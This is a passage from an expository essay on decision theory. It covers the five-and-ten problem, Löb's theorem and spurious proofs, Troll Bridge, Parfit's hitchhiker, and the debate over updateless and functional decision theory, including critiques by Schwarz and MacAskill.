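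| **E** | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| **F** | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

The only ordinary equilibrium without randomizing is F and C, with payoffs of 5 for the row player and 6 for the column player. At first, the row player can guarantee 5 and the column player 3, which leaves three outcomes, with payoffs of (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6). The row player can now guarantee 6 by playing D, and the column player can guarantee 8 by playing A. Only the outcome D and A remains, and it gives both players more than the ordinary equilibrium does.

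Fourny proves that his equilibrium is unique when it exists, and that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. But some games have no such equilibrium. If we remove the ties from the battle of the sexes by slightly changing the payoffs for failing to meet, the method eventually leaves only the two outcomes in which the friends meet. She could then guarantee herself 3 by going to the concert, and he could guarantee himself 3 by going to the match. Each outcome gives one of them only 1, so the method eliminates both outcomes.

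Fourny notes that players reach the same result if they only believe, even wrongly, that they predict each other perfectly. He suggests that this may describe honest people who feel that others can see through them. But if only Ann believes it and Bob is an ordinary defector, she cooperates and gets 0.

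## An agent that already knows which action it will take

Ann's certainty about her own choice caused difficulties because Bob's choice might be correlated with hers. An agent can have the same trouble without another player. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take either a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill, and nothing else is at stake. The agent is a computer program that knows its own source code and runs in a deterministic world. Suppose the agent is certain that it will take the 5.

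An evidential decision theorist values each bill by the payoff the agent should expect if it takes that bill. The 5 is worth 5. Taking the 10 has probability 0, so its value is 0/0, which is undefined. If the agent fills this gap with any number below 5, it takes the 5, as it predicted. It could do this every day without seeing any evidence of a mistake, like the entrant who stays out of a market because of a false belief about the incumbent.

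Jessica Taylor observes in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* that this state is extremely unstable. If the agent takes the 10 with any positive probability e, the 10 is worth 10e/e = 10. The calculation involves no unknown ratio k, because the 10 pays 10 however the agent comes to take it. The missing value is therefore obvious here, but it is hard to find a general rule that supplies it without causing trouble in other problems.

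### Proving that ten dollars are worth nothing

An agent that relies on proofs instead of probabilities can make the same mistake. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) studies Vladimir Slepnev's model of such an agent. The agent uses the standard axioms of arithmetic to look for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes this action, it gets this much". Once it has a proof for each action, it takes the action with the highest payoff.

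In formal logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. So if the agent can prove that it doesn't take the 10, it can also prove that if it takes the 10, it gets 0. (It can prove that it gets a million, too.)

Löb's theorem shows how the agent can end up with such a proof. If the axioms prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, they also prove S. A consistent theory can therefore prove this conditional only for statements it proves anyway.

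Suppose the agent knows the order of its own search. For the 5-dollar bill, it first looks for a proof that the bill pays 5. For the 10-dollar bill, it first looks for a proof that the bill pays 0. The following argument then works:

1. Suppose there is a proof that the agent takes the 5.
2. The agent can't take both bills, so there is also a proof that it doesn't take the 10.
3. There is therefore a proof that if it takes the 10, it gets 0.
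4. The agent finds this proof before any other proof about the 10. It compares 5 with 0 and takes the 5.
5. So if there is a proof that the agent takes the 5, it does take the 5.
6. The axioms are strong enough to prove step 5. By Löb's theorem, they therefore prove that the agent takes the 5.

The supposition in step 1 is therefore true, and the agent takes the 5 for the reason in step 4. None of the statements it proved is false, because it never takes the 10. Its mistake is to judge what the 10 would be worth from a statement that is true only because it never takes the 10.

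The argument depends on the order in which the agent searches for proofs. If it first tried to prove, for each bill, that taking it yields 10, it would take the 10. Benson-Tilsen proves that agents of this kind can guarantee the best result, whatever the actions' payoffs, only by starting with the highest possible payoff for every action.

### Random exploration

One repair is to make the agent explore, which means choosing an action at random with some small probability. Every action then has a positive probability and a defined value. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent takes the 10 except when it explores and picks the 5.

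Exploration can be dangerous because an agent that explores forever will eventually press any button within reach, including one that destroys the world. It can also be misleading if rare actions have unusual causes. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent that will almost certainly take an inferior action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. If it learned that it had taken the best action, it would conclude that it was damaged and pay a large sum for a reset.

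Suppose a reset costs 8 dollars, and the agent takes the 10-dollar bill only when the agent is damaged. Given that it takes the 10, it should expect 10 − 8 = 2 dollars, so it takes the 5 instead. If damage accounts for a share r of the occasions on which it takes the 10, its expected payoff given that it takes the 10 is 10 − 8r, which is more than 5 only if r is below 5/8. Like k for the reciprocator and the opportunist, r depends on the relative likelihood of two rare causes of the same action. But taking the 10 doesn't cause damage, so an undamaged agent would do better to take it.

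Even without cosmic rays, an agent may learn that it isn't exploring. Suppose an agent starts a test with accurate probabilities for its own behaviour, receives a message, and then predicts the payoff of each action. The test usually carries out the action with the highest predicted payoff, but 1% of the time it explores by picking an action at random. It scores the agent on its payoff and on the accuracy of its prediction for the action carried out. The message may contain useful news, such as that one of the bills is a forgery, but it may also reveal whether the test is about to explore.

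If the agent ignores the message, it can predict the payoffs from its starting probabilities, but it doesn't learn whether the test is exploring. If it uses the message and learns that the test isn't exploring, every action except the one it will take has probability 0 again. Suppose it then undervalues the 10 and takes the 5. Its starting probabilities were accurate, since it takes the 10 only when the test explores. Its prediction for the 5 is also accurate, and the test doesn't score its false prediction for the 10. The agent therefore makes the original mistake again, even though it explores.

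Exploration makes sense when an agent faces the same choice many times and can use what it learns. In a one-time choice, its only purpose is to keep the probability of each action above zero so that the agent can condition on it.

### Acting against one's own predictions

Vladimir Nesov suggested a different repair for agents that rely on proofs. Before the agent considers any payoffs, it looks for a proof that it won't take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action immediately. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, no such proof can exist, so the agent never proves that the 10 is worth nothing. People who work on the problem call this "playing chicken with the universe".

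Benson-Tilsen finds the repair unsatisfying because the agent seems to undermine its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its program would keep the rule. For agents that assign probabilities to their actions, the natural counterpart is a rule to take any action that has probability 0. In one formal framework, however, this may guarantee only that every action has an infinitesimal probability.

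People can be contrary in the same way. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers whether free choice limits prediction even when the predictor has full information and the agent doesn't decide at random. Someone who always does the opposite of what she hears predicted would be an example.

### Supposing that a program does something else

A causal decision theorist can solve the five-and-ten problem by intervention. She imagines cutting the action off from its usual causes and setting it to "take the 10", in which case the agent gets 10, whatever probability the action had before. But the agent's program and the laws of nature together determine which bill it takes, so she has to imagine a world where a law fails. Taylor notes that such a failure could have important effects besides changing which bill the agent takes.

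It may also be unclear what to cut. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a computer's action arises from many transistors, not from a single event labelled "the action". A model that leaves out the transistors could miss a relevant effect, such as the risk that the machine overheats when a choice needs more computation.

One could instead suppose that the agent's algorithm has a different output. This supposition is a counterpossible, meaning it is logically impossible, because logic determines what a deterministic algorithm outputs. It would change the output of every copy of the algorithm, so a program that played the prisoner's dilemma against its copy would cooperate. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) try to formalize this idea in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*.

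Their first attempt is a diagram like those causal theorists use, with the algorithm's output as one of its nodes. To draw it, one has to recognize the same algorithm wherever it occurs, even in another programming language. One also has to know how changing an algorithm would affect similar algorithms that aren't copies of it, and nobody has a general rule for this.

Their second attempt, like Slepnev's agent, relies on proofs. It avoids the five-and-ten mistake when a program examines its own options and tries the best outcomes first, but it can fail when the program examines another program's options. Suppose High, Med and Low pay 3, 2 and 1, and we ask which action would be best for a program that always returns Low. We can prove that this program doesn't return Med, and therefore that if it returns Med, the payoff is 3. If the search checks Med before High, it selects Med.

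Soares and Fallenstein doubt that a satisfactory general method exists. If a deterministic program returned something other than its actual output, some law of logic would have to fail, and they aren't sure it is meaningful to ask which one. Goodman's example of the match is easier because one can suppose that somebody struck it.

### Defining the missing value as a limit

Taylor keeps evidential decision theory and defines the missing value as a limit, much as Selten and Spohn did for games. Her agent consults an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about conditional probabilities, including questions about programs that use the oracle. The agent asks whether success is more likely given that it takes one bill or given that it takes the other, and follows the answer.

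The oracle's answers affect what the agent does, so they have to be accurate about behaviour that they help to produce. This requirement alone doesn't stop the agent from always taking the 5, because if the agent never takes the 10, any answer about the 10 counts as accurate.

Taylor therefore requires the oracle's behaviour to be a limit of cases in which every possible set of answers has positive probability. In each of those cases, the agent sometimes takes the 10, so an accurate oracle has to rate it above the 5. The same must hold in the limit, so the agent takes the 10. Taylor proves that a suitable oracle exists for any finite collection of programs of the kind she considers. For choices among three or more actions, she splits the decision into a series of two-way choices, but she later noted that this sometimes fails.

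Taking the limit does not solve the problem of cosmic rays. If they make the agent take the 10 once in a trillion times, that action has positive probability, so its value is already defined. With a reset cost of 8, that value is 2. Adding a far smaller chance that the agent takes the 10 undamaged barely changes the value, so the agent can still end up taking the 5.

In two-player games, both players consult the same conditional oracle, so their choices can be correlated, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are possible in the prisoner's dilemma. If every combination of actions has positive probability, each player must expect the same payoff from all of their actions. Spohn's dependency equilibria meet the same condition when every outcome has positive probability. If some combinations have probability zero, it is hard to say in general which outcomes are possible, because that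 depends on how the payoffs of the unused actions behave near the limit.

The results aren't always the best that similar players could get. In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other and each wants the other to swerve. In one version, both would average 4.05 if each drove straight 10% of the time. This isn't an equilibrium, because each would gain by always driving straight, but there are equilibria in which both average 4. So Taylor's limit works well for the two bills, where every small error supports the same choice, but it doesn't settle games in which different errors support different choices.

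### Troll Bridge

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent draws an absurd conclusion about the 10-dollar bill, while in Sam Eisenstat's Troll Bridge problem it draws a conclusion about itself. The agent gets 10 if it crosses a bridge safely and 0 if it stays where it is. If it crosses and the axioms it reasons with are inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

The agent again acts on the best payoff it can prove. As *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains, a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so the agent can't prove that crossing is safe. One might expect it to remain unsure about the bridge. But it can prove that crossing leads to an explosion:

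1. Suppose there is a proof that if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up.
2. Suppose the agent crosses anyway. It can prove that staying pays 0, which is better than −10, so it must also have found a proof that crossing pays something else.
3. The axioms then prove two different payoffs for a crossing that really takes place. They are therefore inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge.
4. So if there is a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing does lead to one.
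5. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof, and the agent stays where it is.

An agent that acts only on proofs understandably stays, but so does an agent that weighs risks. Suppose this agent gives probability 0 to anything it can disprove, takes any action that has probability 0, and otherwise maximizes conditional expected payoff. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because it gave crossing probability 0. By a similar argument, the agent becomes certain that crossing would end in an explosion.

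The agent refuses to cross however small a probability p it gives to its reasoning being unsound. If it simply weighed the risk that the bridge would blow up in that case, crossing would be worth 10 − 20p, and it should cross whenever p was below 1/2. It would give up the 10 even if it stood to lose only a millionth of a unit in an explosion. An agent that learns from experience can cross safely many times, then find the proof and never cross again.

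We can describe the agent as having two possible types, sound and unsound. It expects a sound agent to stay, so it treats crossing as proof that it is unsound. Bruce reasoned similarly when he concluded from Rita's unexpected pass that she was confused. Unlike Bruce, the agent is judging its own move, and it does so before making it.

The main objection is that this reasoning is circular. Crossing looks like a sign of unsoundness only because a sound agent would refuse to cross, and the agent refuses because crossing looks like a sign of unsoundness. A chess player who reasoned this way might reject a good move because she would have to be mad to play it, without working out where it leads. The agent also reasons as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing the bridge. Evidential decision theory faces a similar objection in the hypothetical case where a brain lesion causes both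 smoking and cancer. Refusing to smoke would be evidence against having the lesion, but it wouldn't prevent cancer.

In the agent's defence, the troll's rule refers to the agent's reasons, so those reasons are relevant to what happens on the bridge. Given how the agent makes decisions, it would cross only if something had gone wrong, and the proof is valid. Also, if an agent's expectation of what an act would bring differs from its expectation given that it performs the act, someone can offer it a set of bets on which it is sure to lose money. This is a reason not to drop the evidential expectation just because it is inconvenient.

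But the defence assumes the decision rule that is in question. An agent that used a different rule might cross soundly and get 10. One proposal is to let the two expectations agree in actual situations but differ inside a hypothetical argument. The agent could then have a proof that crossing was bad and still value crossing at 10, so the proof would fail at step 2. This would also avoid the losing bets, but the proposal describes what a theory should achieve and does not yet supply one.

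### Whether deliberation leaves room for prediction

The agent in the original five-and-ten problem is certain of what it will do while it is still choosing. Some philosophers think a rational agent can't be. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) illustrates the appeal of this view with a friend who comes into some money and tells you he will gamble it away. He agrees that other uses would be better, but says he is only making a prediction that anyone who knows him would make. Something seems wrong with his attitude, because he is speculating about a matter that is his to decide.

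Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn developed this thought into the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction. In its weak form, stated in Levi's *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), someone who is choosing must regard each of her options as a serious possibility. An option can still have probability zero on this version, because an event of probability zero may be possible, such as drawing a particular number at random from between 0 and 1. The strong form is that she shouldn't assign her options any probabilities. If the strong form is right, her own acts never have probability zero while she is choosing.

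Levi argues for the strong form with a bet. Suppose Carla prefers the 10-dollar bill to the 5, and someone offers her a ticket that pays $1 if she takes the 10. She can buy the ticket and then take the 10, so she profits at any price below $1. If the price she would pay measures her degree of belief, she is certain that she will take the 10. By the weak thesis, taking the 5 is then no longer an option for her. The same argument applies to any choice, so an agent's only options would be the ones she already considers best, and a theory of rational choice could not rule out any of them.

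Levi and Spohn think such probabilities are useless in deliberation, though Levi doesn't claim they are incoherent. Carla needs the probabilities of outcomes given each act, and Levi doesn't require her to get these by dividing by the probability of the act. This removes 0/0 from the five-and-ten problem, since she can expect 10 given that she takes the 10. In harder cases, such as the prisoner's dilemma between similar players, she still needs some basis for choosing the conditional probabilities.

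Włodek Rabinowicz objected that Carla's willingness to buy the ticket and take the 10 doesn't show that she would buy the ticket on its own. If she had any doubt that she would take the 10, she might not want to pay almost a dollar for the ticket. Levi replied that if she doubts this, she doesn't regard buying the ticket and taking the 10 as something she can simply choose, so she isn't in the situation he described.

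Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, finds a use for the disputed act probabilities. He discusses Andy Egan's proposed counterexample to causal decision theory, in which you are considering whether to shoot a tyrant. There is a 30% chance that you have a brain lesion that would make you miss, with terrible results. Shooting is worth 10 without the lesion and −10 with it, so it seems to be worth 4 on average, and refraining is worth 0. But 70% of people with the lesion shoot, compared with 10% of people without it. If you notice that you are about to shoot, the probability that you have the lesion rises to 75%, and shooting is worth −5. Your leaning toward an act is evidence about your type, and here a causal theorist has reason to use it, because the lesion affects what shooting would cause.

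Joyce models deliberation as a gradual process. An act becomes more probable if it is better than what the agent currently expects on average, and less probable if it is worse. In one version, the agent multiplies each act's probability by the act's value and divides by the current average. With the two bills, this doubles the odds of taking the 10 at each step. An agent who starts with a 1% chance of taking it reaches 56% after seven steps and over 99% after fourteen, but one who starts at 0 stays there. Joyce requires that deliberation never suddenly reduce a worse act's probability to zero, because that would remove the act from consideration.

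He had earlier answered Levi, arguing that the betting argument rests on a flawed way of measuring belief and that free agents need to be able to form beliefs about their own acts. Alan Hájek goes further in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), rebutting many of the main arguments for the thesis and suggesting uses for probabilities of one's own options. According to Vavova, Hájek considers the thesis implausible and in conflict with mainstream epistemology and decision theory.

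Part of the dispute may be about words. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* argues that the thesis holds if we define degrees of belief by betting behaviour, as Frank Ramsey did, but fails under a trivial extension of his model. The two sides may also be describing different moments. Schwarz (2020) explains in *Objects of Choice* that in standard models of deliberation, an agent who decides on an act also becomes certain of it. The other acts would then drop to probability zero when she makes up her mind, not before. Schwarz wonders whether even this certainty is reasonable, since few people would bet their lives on having made a particular decision.

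The advice to stay unsure until one has decided is sensible for the friend with the money, and it would keep the agent from dismissing the 10-dollar bill too early. But it doesn't help a program that can work out its own action from its source code before it acts. Levi could say that such a program isn't really deliberating, but the program would still end up with 5 dollars instead of 10. His thesis also lets other people predict the agent's choice, and they may give one of its options probability zero while it is still deciding.

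## Parfit's hitchhiker with a perfect predictor

In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, another person's opinion of what an agent would do determines whether he lives, whereas in the five-and-ten problem the agent's opinion of what it would do affects nobody else. A traveller is dying in the desert. A driver will take him to town only if she foresees that he will pay her there, where she will have no way to make him. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets the fare at $1,000 and the traveller's loss if he dies at the equivalent of $1,000,000. In that version, the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy.

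Once he is in town, the traveller gains nothing by paying. Causal decision theorists therefore advise him to keep the money. Evidential theorists agree, because he already knows he is safe, so learning that he had paid would only tell him that he was $1,000 poorer. But the driver will probably leave behind anyone who would follow this advice. If she judges both kinds of traveller correctly 99% of the time, someone who would pay loses $10,990 on average and someone who wouldn't loses $990,000. Even if she is right only 51% of the time, those who would pay lose less on average, $490,510 compared with $510,000.

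### What a perfect driver has to predict

If the driver cannot be wrong, a traveller who never pays never reaches town, so asking what he would do there means assuming a contradiction. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so one can prove both that he would pay and that he wouldn't. But the driver needs an answer before she can decide whether to take him.

Suppose her rule is to take him exactly when "if I take him, he pays" is true. In formal logic, this statement is true whenever she doesn't take him. So if she leaves a non-payer behind, the statement is true and the rule requires her to take him. If she takes him, it is false and the rule requires her to leave him. She therefore can't follow the rule with a non-payer. The closest-world theory of counterfactuals doesn't help if we hold her perfection fixed, because then no possible world contains a non-payer she has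 rescued, and on the orthodox view this makes it vacuously true that he would pay.

A commenter on *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game* points out that unless we define the prediction, we can't even rule out that a traveller who never pays ends up in town with his money.

### One mistake in ten thousand

The difficulty disappears if the driver can make even a rare mistake. In *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, Chris Leong (2018) imagines a random draw from the numbers 1 to 10,000. If the number is 1, the driver takes the traveller whether or not he would pay, and otherwise her forecast is perfect. Suppose the number is 120 and she leaves a non-payer behind. We can easily imagine that the number had been 1, and then he would have reached town and kept his money.

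One might therefore treat a perfect driver as the limit of drivers who make fewer and fewer mistakes, much as Selten used trembles. Leong objects that a traveller may respond differently to a perfect driver than to an almost perfect one. For example, he may be willing to pay a driver who can't be wrong, but feel that he owes nothing to one who may have picked him up by accident. He keeps his money at every positive error rate, however small, so the limit wrongly suggests that he would also cheat a perfect driver. This happens because trembles change the situation he is responding to.

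### Impossible situations and impossible inputs

Leong's own solution is to ask about the traveller's input instead of his situation. Suppose the traveller is a computer program, and "town" is the input describing his arrival, including what he knows about the driver. If the program never pays, the traveller will never reach town. But we can still ask what the program would return for the input "town", just as we can ask what a calculator would display for a sum nobody will type in. Every real program does something with any input, even if it only crashes.

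A perfect driver can take the traveller exactly when the traveller's program returns "pay" on the input "town". A non-payer cannot arrive in town without contradiction, so we feed his program the observations that a traveller who could arrive would make there.

Leong notes that this can be ambiguous if different observations describe the same situation. Suppose a traveller would pay if he arrived by day but not at night. The driver's question then has no answer until the model specifies the time of arrival, even if the time seems irrelevant to the problem.

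The proposal also doesn't cover every impossible situation. In the follow-up *A Short Note on UDT*, Leong mentions situations that exclude agents because of their source code rather than how they would respond. If a driver refused every agent whose program contained a certain line, what such an agent would do in town wouldn't explain why it never got there.

For readers who doubt that a driver could predict perfectly, Leong's *Perfect Predictor* suggests imagining one who has the agent's source code and knows the input it will receive. A machine fault or a hacker could still make her forecast wrong, but Leong considers the abstraction good enough.

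### Choosing a whole policy

The same idea gives the traveller a way to choose. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) describes an agent with source code S that receives an input X. The agent works out what would follow if S returned one output on X instead of another. Any program that runs S on X would get the same output, including one that does so to predict the agent. People now call Dai's proposal updateless decision theory.

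In a later version, the agent chooses a policy, which is a map from every possible input to an act. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes the procedure. Before looking at its input, the agent calculates the expected payoff of every map and selects the best one. It then looks up the act that this map assigns to the input it has received. In the hitchhiker problem, only the entry for "town" matters:

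| Act on the input "town" | What the driver does | Traveller's loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Pay** | Takes him | $1,000 |
| **Keep the money** | Leaves him | $1,000,000 |

Both rows describe a consistent course of events. The contradiction arose from having a traveller who never pays reach town, which happens in neither row. In the second row, the traveller never uses his entry for "town", but the driver still leaves him because of it.

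The theory is "updateless" because the agent doesn't revise its probabilities when it receives an input. A traveller who arrives in town has learned that he is safe, but he still acts on the policy that looked best beforehand.

This can cost the agent money. In one of Dai's examples, Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin. She asks the agent for $100 if it lands heads, and if it lands tails she gives him $10,000, but only if she predicts that he would have paid after heads. A policy of paying gains $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent pays. But when the coin lands heads, he loses $100 and gets nothing in return. By Gauthier's 1994 standard, the hitchhiker should pay, because losing $1,000 is better than dying, but the agent who sees heads should not, because he would have been better off without the policy.

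### Nesov's disagreement

Nesov objected to Leong's claim that it is meaningless to ask what an agent does in an impossible situation. An agent in such a situation may be unable to tell that it is impossible. If she always assumes that what she sees is possible, she will sometimes be wrong, and her mistake matters if a predictor in a real situation bases a decision on what she would do.

Nesov's method is to find every part of a situation that depends on the agent's decision, including the driver's forecast, and remove the agent from each. This leaves holes in the description. One then fills them all with "pay", or all with "keep the money", and compares the results. No contradiction arises, because the description no longer contains the program that determined the answer.

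It is hard to identify which parts of the world depend on the agent's answer. If her answer is "no", one can treat a piece of paper with "no" written on it as equivalent to her, but changing her answer wouldn't change the paper.

In the discussion of *A Short Note on UDT*, Nesov accepted that inputs are easier to describe than impossible situations, but thought inputs would be harder to reason about in unexpected cases. He also came to agree that something was wrong with the hitchhiker problem as Leong understood it, and said that updateless decision theory couldn't handle it either. He took the usual reading to be that the desert and the town are separate scenarios, so a traveller can be in town while remembering a driver who expected him not to pay and didn't take him there.

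Leong replied that updateless decision theory already avoids the problem by using inputs. To reason about a contradictory situation directly, an agent would need a logic that tolerates contradictions. Several such logics are probably available, and some agents couldn't use any of them, but every real agent responds to its inputs.

Leong and Nesov seem to be answering partly different questions. The driver can use Leong's method to work out what to predict about a particular traveller, whereas Nesov's lets the traveller compare his options. Nesov's warning about mistakes in impossible situations applies to both methods.

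### A traveller who knows he can't be there

A traveller who receives an impossible input may recognize it as impossible and respond differently for that reason. The driver's question is still meaningful, since the traveller's program returns an output, but that output can lead the driver to leave him to die.

Suppose that on the input "town", the traveller's program first looks for a proof that it won't pay. If it finds one, it concludes that a perfect driver would never have brought him here, so nothing he does here matters, and it keeps the money. Otherwise it pays. This may seem harmless, because he intends to keep the money only in situations that can't happen. But if the program can search long enough, Löb's theorem has the same effect as in the five-and-ten problem:

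1. Suppose there is a proof that the program doesn't pay on the input "town".
2. The program finds the proof and keeps the money.
3. So if there is a proof that it doesn't pay, it doesn't pay.
4. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof.

The program would therefore keep the money, so the driver leaves the traveller in the desert. The traveller was right that he could never be in town, but only because he would have treated being there as unimportant.

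Nesov's rule of "playing chicken" would prevent this, because the program would pay as soon as it proved that it wouldn't pay. A simpler precaution is to pay on the input "town" without first checking whether that input is possible.

### Functional decision theory and transparent boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares reach a similar result with functional decision theory. Their agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. When she imagines a different output, she also imagines changes in everything that depends on the function, including accurate forecasts of her act, but not in things merely correlated with her act, such as the brain lesion in the smoking example. In the version they prefer, she chooses whole policies, as in updateless decision theory.

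Yudkowsky and Soares compare the hitchhiker with a variant of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. One box contains $1,000. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the other only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Paying the driver is equivalent to leaving the $1,000. Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this is because the money is vivid in one problem and death is vivid in the other, or because cheating someone who saved your life seems immoral.

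Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and the agent takes both boxes if the large one is empty. If she would take only the large box when it is full, her expected payoff is

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

If she would take both boxes when the large one is full, it is

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

A functional decision theorist leaves the $1,000 even when she can see the million, because when she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines a situation in which the large box is probably empty.

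With a perfect predictor, someone who sees the million is certain to leave the $1,000. Leong (2019) observes in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* that only one choice then fits the facts, so the question of what she should do is trivial. To get a real decision problem, he erases the information about whether the box is full and which choice she will make. Two kinds of agent remain, those who take one box and get $1,000,000 and those who take both and get $1,000.

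### Does the agent have to suppose something impossible?

If the traveller chooses a policy, his situation no longer contains a contradiction, but his reasoning may still contain one. To consider keeping the money, he has to suppose that a function that returns "pay" returns something else, which is a counterpossible, a supposition that is logically impossible. Dai left such suppositions to a "mathematical intuition" that he didn't specify. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of them the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory.

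Kocurek argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that most agents don't need such suppositions. The phrase "the agent's decision algorithm" can refer to the function the agent actually uses, or to whichever function he would use in the imagined situation. Similarly, "if the number of planets had been nine" describes a possible situation, but "if eight had been nine" does not. A traveller can therefore suppose that his algorithm, whatever it is, returns "keep the money", which is possible because he could have had a different algorithm.

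An agent has to make the impossible supposition only if he is certain that he would still have the same function if its output were different. Few people know their own decision procedure well enough to be certain of this. A program that can read its own source code might, and functional decision theory was meant for artificial agents from the start.

Yudkowsky and Soares considered asking what would happen if the agent used a different function, but rejected this approach. The predictor studies the agent's actual function, so one would still have to imagine her making forecasts as if that function behaved differently. This seems less of a problem for the hitchhiker, because if he had been a different sort of person, the driver would have been looking at someone different. The problem is more serious when the forecast comes from a copy of the agent's program that would exist whatever program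 the agent was running.

Kocurek also thinks that agents who do need counterpossibles have ways to make sense of them. He lists accounts that add impossible worlds to the closest-world theory, accounts that include mathematical facts in causal diagrams, and his own preferred account, on which the agent imagines using words with different meanings. None of these accounts settles which impossible situations or reinterpretations are reasonable, and he accepts that this depends on the context. Goodman's problem of which facts to hold fixed therefore remains. For example, Schwarz (2018) asks in *On Functional Decision Theory* whether we may suppose that a function gives a different output for one decision problem while its outputs for other problems stay fixed.

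### Schwarz's objection

Schwarz mainly objects that functional decision theory gives bad advice. Suppose a blackmailer has discovered a secret that would ruin you, and you can keep it hidden by paying $1 once, knowing that nothing like this will happen again. A functional decision theorist refuses to pay, because a blackmailer who predicts her choices extremely reliably would probably have left her alone if she was going to refuse. Schwarz considers this irrelevant because you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

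He also questions the claim that followers of functional decision theory do better. Among people who see two full transparent boxes, those who take both get $1,000 more. Followers of functional decision theory do better only if we also count how often each kind of person sees a full box. In some cases they do badly even overall. Suppose a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he values existing, and his father probably followed functional decision theory when facing the same choice. If the theory had advised against having children, the man would probably not exist. So he follows its advice to have children and is worse off than a causal decision theorist would be.

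A commenter called artifax replied that if the predictors are perfect, the situations where causal decision theorists do better are logically impossible. A perfect predictor never shows two full boxes to someone who would take both, and a perfect blackmailer never threatens someone who would refuse. If predictors make occasional mistakes, these situations are possible but rare. Schwarz answered that he had meant predictors who make mistakes. He also doesn't think average success across a population is the right test of a decision theory. He prefers to compare how agents do in a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about.

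This reply is stronger when the predictor is perfect, because then no traveller who reaches town keeps the money. The driver leaves behind everyone who would act on the causal theorist's advice. The causal theorist can still say that a rescued traveller would gain $1,000 by breaking his word, if "would" refers to what his act would cause. But the probability that he gets this gain is zero, and being willing to take it costs him $1,000,000.

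Another defender argued that a person who seems to be facing blackmail may be only a hypothetical version of herself, whose response determines whether the real blackmail happens. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. His reply is less convincing if the predictor runs a detailed simulation, because the simulated person would be just as sure. But Leong notes that a predictor may not need a simulation, since general reasoning about someone can be enough.

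### MacAskill's bomb

William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, proposed a more extreme case, in which an agent has to take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but the box contains a bomb that will kill the agent. A predictor put the bomb there because she predicted the agent would take Right. If she had predicted Left, she would not have put a bomb in it. As *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* explains, she is wrong only once in a trillion trillion times, and the agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn from the choice.

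A functional decision theorist takes Left, although she can see the bomb. A policy of taking Left almost always saves $100 and kills her with a probability of 10⁻²⁴, so it has the higher expected payoff unless she values her life at more than $10²⁶. But once she sees the bomb, she is choosing between losing $100 and dying.

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* defends FDT on the grounds that the predictor's forecast and the agent's act both depend on the agent's decision procedure. If that procedure leads to Left, there is almost certainly no bomb. This is a good argument for wanting to be someone who would take Left, but it is much less persuasive as advice to a person who can see that the predictor has made its one mistake.

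The example depends on the predictor's mistake, because if the predictor were perfect, nobody who would take Left would ever see a bomb, and a policy of taking Left would save $100 at no risk. An agent's response to the bomb would then be like a non-payer's response to arriving in town: it would affect what the predictor does, but the agent would never have to carry it out. So someone can accept functional decision theory for perfect predictors and still doubt that an agent should carry out such a policy after a rare error.

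### Gauthier's constrained maximizers

Schwarz notes that functional decision theory closely resembles a proposal in David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Gauthier contrasts two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always chooses the act that is best for her, given what she expects others to do. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people she expects to cooperate too, as long as this is better for her than mutual defection, and defects against everyone else. If people could read each other's dispositions perfectly, constrained maximizers would cooperate with each other and nobody could exploit them.

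Gauthier also works out when the disposition pays if people are "translucent", so that others can read them only imperfectly. With the payoffs from the first section, mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each player and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Let r be the proportion of constrained maximizers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognize each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise both defect. When one meets a straightforward maximizer, she mistakes him for one of her own kind with probability q, and he exploits her. The average payoffs are:

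- constrained maximizer: 1 + rp − (1 − r)q
- straightforward maximizer: 1 + 2rq

The constrained maximizer does better when rp is greater than (1 + r)q, which means that

p / q > 1 + 1/r.

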